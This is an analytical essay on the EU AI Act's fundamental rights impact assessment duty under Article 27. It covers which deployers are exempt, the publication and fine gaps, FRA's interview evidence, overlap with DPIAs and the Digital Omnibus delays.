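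A bank that uses AI to score applicants for consumer loans must also write a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), although it is a private company and provides no public service. The relevant entry in Annex III covers systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals but excludes those that detect financial fraud, so a bank that freezes accounts flagged by fraud-detection software does not need a FRIA for that software.

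A private employer that uses software to screen CVs doesn't have to write a FRIA. The software is high-risk because recruitment is in Annex III, and the employer has other duties, such as telling applicants that it uses the system. But the employer is neither a public body nor a provider of public services, and hiring is not one of the two uses for which every deployer must write a FRIA. A city that used the same software to hire clerks would have to write one. On a literal reading, a private company running a public hospital would too, because Article 27 covers deployers that provide public services, even when they use the system for something else. An applicant's protection therefore depends on who is hiring, even if the software and the risk of discrimination are the same.

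The campaign's own example, a shopping centre with facial authentication, falls outside Article 27 for two reasons. First, Annex III of the final Act excludes systems used only for biometric verification from its list of high-risk systems. Verification includes authentication, according to the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act. Second, the centre is a private business that provides no public service, so it would not have to write a FRIA even if it scanned every visitor's face and compared it with a list of suspected shoplifters. That would be remote biometric identification, which is high-risk where the law permits it at all.

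### What the public can read

The duty to publish comes from Article 49, not Article 27. Article 49 requires public authorities, and those acting on their behalf, to register their use of Annex III systems in the EU database, except for critical infrastructure systems. Under Annex VIII, Section C, they must enter their contact details, those of whoever submits the entry, a link to the provider's entry for the system, a summary of the FRIA's findings and a summary of any DPIA.

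This gives the woman whose claim the software flagged roughly what Parliament's text would have given her. She can look up the town and read a summary of the risks it expected. A customer the bank turns down can't do the same, because the bank has to send its FRIA to the authority but doesn't have to register its use of the system.

Under Article 49(4), deployers in policing, migration, asylum and border control register in a closed section of the database, which only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. They enter only the contact details and the link. In November 2023, the presidency had proposed a "secure non-public database" with limited information for law enforcement. A police force must still write a FRIA for software that predicts reoffending, and must normally notify the market surveillance authority of the results, but it doesn't have to put a summary even in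 the closed section. The September letter had most emphasized the need for the FRIA as a safeguard on public power in these fields.

### The missing fine

Article 99(4) of the Act sets fines of up to €15 million or, for companies, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. The fines apply only to breaches of the articles that the paragraph lists. For deployers, the 2024 text lists Article 26, on their general duties, and Article 50, on transparency, but not Article 27, so these fines do not cover a deployer that skips its FRIA.

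Article 26 requires public authorities to comply with the registration duty in Article 49, which includes summarising the findings of the FRIA in the database. A town without a FRIA has no findings to summarise, so a regulator might be able to fine it for an incomplete registration, though not for the missing assessment itself. The bank has no registration duty, so it can't be fined this way.

Article 99 requires member states to set penalties for infringements of the Act in general, so a country could fill the gap with a fine for a missing FRIA. Each country also decides whether, and how far, authorities can fine public bodies. One town could therefore be fined for skipping its assessment while a town across the border risked only a warning.

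## Where the two sides still disagree, and the evidence

The groups behind the campaign judged the final Act harshly but took some pride in Article 27. Access Now's *The EU AI Act*, a statement of March 2024, called the law as a whole a failure for human rights. AlgorithmWatch called the FRIA one of the campaign's "big wins" but said loopholes had weakened it. In a joint assessment published on 3 April, Amnesty International's *EU’s AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), staff of EDRi, Access Now and seven other organisations took credit for persuading the EU institutions to adopt FRIAs but doubted that the Act's version would prevent violations.

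The duty to carry out these assessments does not apply until 2 December 2027, so nobody can yet settle the argument by reading finished ones. The most useful evidence so far is about what organisations do when assessments are not required.

### What organisations assess when nobody makes them

That evidence comes from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), which advises the EU institutions on rights. FRA's *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025) draws on 38 interviews with providers and deployers of systems that were probably high-risk, and with experts on such systems. The interviews covered asylum, education, employment, policing and public benefits in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. Eighteen members of the public also took part in focus groups and interviews.

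None of the providers or deployers assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. They mostly looked at data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks, and some also tested for bias. Hardly anyone considered the rights most specific to their own field. Nobody in education mentioned the right to education, nobody in policing the presumption of innocence, and nobody in public benefits the right to social security.

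More interviewees knew about discrimination than in the agency's 2020 study, but this awareness often led to little action. One deployer in employment measured its system's bias by gender and age, which made staff more aware of the problem, but the organisation didn't change any process or policy. A provider of software that detects asylum seekers' dialects saw no risk to the right to asylum, then conceded that the output might influence the decision. An expert explained that if the software gets the dialect wrong, officials will presume that the applicant is lying.

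Thirty-eight interviews can't show how common any of this is, and they took place between summer 2024 and early 2025, when deployers had no official template. The campaign can fairly cite the study as evidence that organisations don't do this work unprompted. Sceptics can use it to argue that many organisations wouldn't know how to do the work if the law required it, and some interviewees did ask for templates and training. Several also expected the Act to help them build better systems and compete on equal terms, which counts against the view that the Act is only a burden.

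### Private deployers outside the duty

After the deal, the campaign said little about the private deployers exempt from the duty. The joint verdict lists three shortcomings of the FRIA, and the exemption of most private deployers isn't among them. The groups did object that private deployers don't have to register their use of a system. In *Packed with Loopholes*, Day, Iwańska and colleagues (2024) list much the same three shortcomings, even though they had wanted companies included. Both texts describe the FRIA as a duty on "deployers of high-risk AI systems", without mentioning that most private deployers are exempt.

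Others did notice the limited coverage. ECNL's *EU reaches agreement on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) reported days after the final trilogue that only some private deployers would be covered. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), from the Spanish consumer federation CECU, lists "limited scope" first among its criticisms.

Most private deployers are exempt, but the gap is narrower than that sounds. Police forces, border agencies, courts and benefits offices are nearly all public, and banks and insurers are covered for the uses that matter most. The exempt deployers are mainly employers, along with some private education companies and businesses that use biometric systems. Employers are still a very large group, and hiring decisions are among those that affect people most.

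The best reply is that an employer without a FRIA duty must still comply with equality law and, in many cases, write a DPIA. The provider of its recruitment software must also manage risks to fundamental rights throughout the system's life.

One interviewee told FRA that job recommendation systems tend to suggest transport jobs to men and healthcare jobs to women, because the existing workforce is divided that way. A provider can measure this pattern, but only the recruiter can assess whether anyone misses out on a job as a result, because that depends on how the recruiter uses the recommendations. Three experts on AI in employment thought that using AI responsibly in recruitment would require some form of rights assessment.

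Employers could carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) voluntarily. A consultant who assesses AI systems told FRA that many clients ask for a "light version of the FRIA" even for systems that the Act does not class as high-risk. But the consultant sells these assessments, and the clients who seek them are presumably more conscientious than most. One provider, by contrast, said its customers had shown too little interest in fundamental rights for it to develop internal guidelines. On this evidence, the exemption is a serious gap for job applicants and workers but a fairly small one elsewhere.

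### Assessments that outsiders cannot read or influence

In December 2023, ECNL warned that without transparency and outside participation, FRIAs could become "human rights washing". The joint verdict of April 2024 said more specifically that civil society has no legally binding way to contribute to an assessment, and that the public won't learn when police or migration authorities use a system.

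Defenders of the final text can point out that the market surveillance authority normally receives the results, and that bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain documentation. The police also have legitimate reasons to keep some methods secret, and deployers are free to consult people.

Two deployers of an AI system that helps asylum officials search for information about applicants' home countries told FRA in interviews that they don't inform applicants about it. One added that applicants therefore can't challenge the use of AI on appeal, only the failure to consider a relevant source. Another respondent pointed out that officials don't explain how they choose their sources today either. So the software may be no worse than the old method, but applicants' lawyers still can't use an assessment of a system they don't know about.

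In education, misplaced reassurance was a bigger problem than secrecy. One deployer described a letter telling parents that the AI's analyses of their children's reading were "completely objective", and there was no formal way to complain about the results. FRA's researchers discussed such systems with six parents, only one of whom had known they existed. The parents soon pointed out that the software might misunderstand a dialect or a stutter, and that reading aloud might carry different risks from reading silently.

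Consultation isn't the only way to discover a risk, since professionals found problems too. One deployer realised that the software might underrate children who speak another language at home, and asked the provider to change the texts. Six parents are far too few to measure how much consultation adds, and the study did not compare assessments made with and without the people affected. Still, it suggests the campaign was right that people without technical training can say something useful about these systems.

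Data protection law already requires more participation than Article 27 does. Under Article 35(9) of the GDPR, an organisation writing a data protection impact assessment must, where appropriate, seek the views of the people whose data it will use or of their representatives. The town may therefore have to ask claimants about its use of their data, but not about the other effects of flagging their claims. No obvious principle justifies this difference.

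For now, anything beyond the legal minimum depends on voluntary guidance. ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights published a guide to FRIAs in 2025. CADE's *ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights publish guide* describes its purpose as turning the legal requirements into meaningful governance instead of a formal compliance exercise. Mantelero's *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (2026), a method for researchers with EU funding, includes a section on participation and a notice that it is not official EU guidance. A town can ignore both documents and still comply with Article 27.

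### Using a system despite the risks

The joint verdict's most basic objection was that Article 27 does not require deployers to judge whether a risk is acceptable, or to prevent it where they can. They only have to plan a response, it said, "likely once the harm has already been done". Day and colleagues added that public authorities don't have to consider the effect on the rule of law, which the September 2023 letter had called for.

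One counterargument is that a ban the town applies to itself adds little, because rules other than Article 27 can also stop a system. Under Article 79, a market surveillance authority can investigate a system that may endanger fundamental rights and, if the system breaches the Act, order the operator to correct or withdraw it. Article 82 lets the authority act against a system that endangers rights even if it complies with the Act. A data protection authority can ban the processing of personal data. FRA also pointed out that deployers can assess risks, but only courts can ultimately decide whether someone has violated a right.

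The town can switch on the software the same day it notifies the authority, so the authority's powers help the first claimants only if an official reads the notification promptly and acts on it. FRA's earlier research on the GDPR found that some data protection authorities already lacked resources, partly because EU laws keep giving them new tasks. Under the AI Act, data protection authorities also supervise high-risk systems in policing, migration and justice. FRA concluded that self-assessment works properly only alongside independent oversight with enough money and expertise.

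Under the 2024 text of the AI Act, equality bodies and similar institutions could request documents directly from whoever held them. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to send these requests through the market surveillance authority, which should respond without undue delay. The institutions keep any direct powers they have under other laws. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper with Access Now, ECNL and others, warned that the extra step could delay access and weaken independent oversight.

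Individuals can complain to the market surveillance authority, but according to Day and colleagues, the authority only has to take the complaint into account, not reply. They also noted that organisations can represent complainants only where consumer rights are involved. So a group could act for a bank's customers but not for protesters filmed by police.

The campaign's explicit ban might not have worked better, because it left deployers to judge their own safeguards, and the FRA interviews suggest that few would have found their own safeguards inadequate. One interviewee believed that the measures in place had ruled out every risk. Many relied on human oversight, with a person making the final decision, although staff tend to accept what the software suggests. A respondent who worked on a system for social insurance claims warned that perhaps "one just presses the button".

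The Act's lack of a ban is probably a smaller loss than its lack of a duty to reduce risks in advance. A town could have satisfied the campaign's draft as easily as it can satisfy the Act, by writing "a clerk reviews every flagged claim." The ban would affect only deployers that admit they have no way to address the risks, while a duty to prevent harm would also cover the many that think they have one, and would give an authority a requirement to enforce.

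### Can a DPIA take the place of a FRIA?

The Digital Omnibus rewrote two paragraphs of Article 27. Paragraph 4 used to provide that the FRIA "shall complement" a DPIA that already met one of the article's obligations. Now the deployer "may" cross-reference the relevant sections of the DPIA in the FRIA or include them directly. Paragraph 5 now also requires the AI Office's questionnaire template to leave room for these references and extracts where relevant.

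The amendment did not change who must write a FRIA, the six parts it must contain or the duty to notify the authority. To avoid repetition, the town can copy the description of its software and the risks to claimants from its DPIA, but only where the DPIA meets the FRIA obligation. It must still write about anyone the DPIA leaves out, such as the claimant's children if the town holds no data about them.

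EDRi and its partners worried that, in practice, deployers might claim that their DPIA covers everything, cite it, and never carry out the rest of the FRIA. The groups accepted cross-references provided that the DPIA actually deals with the same issue. ECNL's *AI Omnibus* (2026) was less critical. ECNL had recommended cross-referencing in its own guide, and it welcomed the fact that the FRIA had survived after some in industry proposed abolishing it. Since ECNL also signed EDRi's paper, the two differ mostly in emphasis.

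EDRi and its partners argued that a good DPIA should consider all fundamental rights, but that most organisations concentrate on data security. This worry is reasonable, and FRA's interviews offer some support for it. One interviewee even thought that a system was not high-risk because it processed no personal data. But because FRA relied on interviews, its study can't show how good the DPIAs themselves were.

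The new wording also has a practical weakness, because Article 27 does not expressly require the deployer to attach the DPIA to the questionnaire it sends the authority. If the town answers the question about risks with "see section 4 of our DPIA", an official may have to request that document to find out what the risks are. The town could avoid this by copying the relevant passage into the questionnaire, but the law lets it do either.

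DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, from Catalonia, offers some evidence that the two assessments can share a document and remain distinct. It opens with a single description of the project, including the AI system and the organisations involved. It then has separate questions on whether the project needs a DPIA and whether it needs a FRIA. The template is 64 pages long, which may be a lot of work for a town with one part-time lawyer.

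In October 2026 the Catalan data protection authority released a lighter tool, a free desktop program that rates four indicators of risk for each right a system affects, according to Rijo (2026), in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*. Rating each right separately should make it harder for deployers to consider only privacy. The scores still depend on the quality of the deployer's judgement, and neither the template nor the program is evidence that any organisation has changed a system as a result.

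Length seems to be a problem with the Dutch IAMA too. The consultant who told FRA about the light FRIA can use the Dutch template, but their organisation has also built a simpler model with questions about 50 fundamental rights. Assessors first establish what the system does and in what context, then leave out the rights that aren't relevant, which makes the work faster. This is one supplier's account of the model's convenience, and it doesn't show whether the shorter model finds fewer problems. It might, because a deployer who strikes out rights at the start could easily strike out the ones that FRA's interviewees never thought of.

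### The delay and the unfinished template

Article 27 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus postponed it by sixteen months, along with the other main duties for Annex III systems. In the recitals, Parliament and the Council attributed the delay to late technical standards and guidance, and to many countries not having set up their authorities in time. EDRi and its partners replied that the EU should have provided the guidance and resources instead of delaying the safeguards.

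For some systems the wait will be longer, or indefinite. The Act's main duties do not apply to a high-risk system that was on the market before the new date, 2 December 2027, unless its design later changes significantly. Under the Omnibus recitals, this exemption covers a whole type and model, so if a supplier lawfully sells one copy before that date, later copies with the same design are exempt too. A bank could therefore buy an unchanged credit scoring system in 2029 and, on the natural reading, not have to write a FRIA. EDRi and ECNL both expect providers to rush products onto the market for this reason.

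Older systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. If the town's welfare software is already on the market when the duty starts, the woman whose claim it flags may have to wait until 2030 for a summary of the assessment. The first compulsory FRIAs, from December 2027, will cover new systems. They may not be typical, because the deployers will have had years of warning and will be using the newest products.

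The AI Office's template is also still a draft. The European Commission announced a consultation on it in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. Article 27 lists what a FRIA must contain but gives no method for judging how serious a risk is, so much depends on the questions in the template. Academics have been trying to supply those questions since the Act's adoption. Mantelero (2024), for example, set out the elements of a model template in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*.

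FRA, which is helping the AI Office with the official template, wants it to cover privacy, equality and access to a remedy in every case, with guidance and examples for each high-risk area. A benefits office would then at least see the right to social security mentioned. The template could also limit the shortcut that worries EDRi by asking deployers who refer to a DPIA to state which people and rights the DPIA leaves out.
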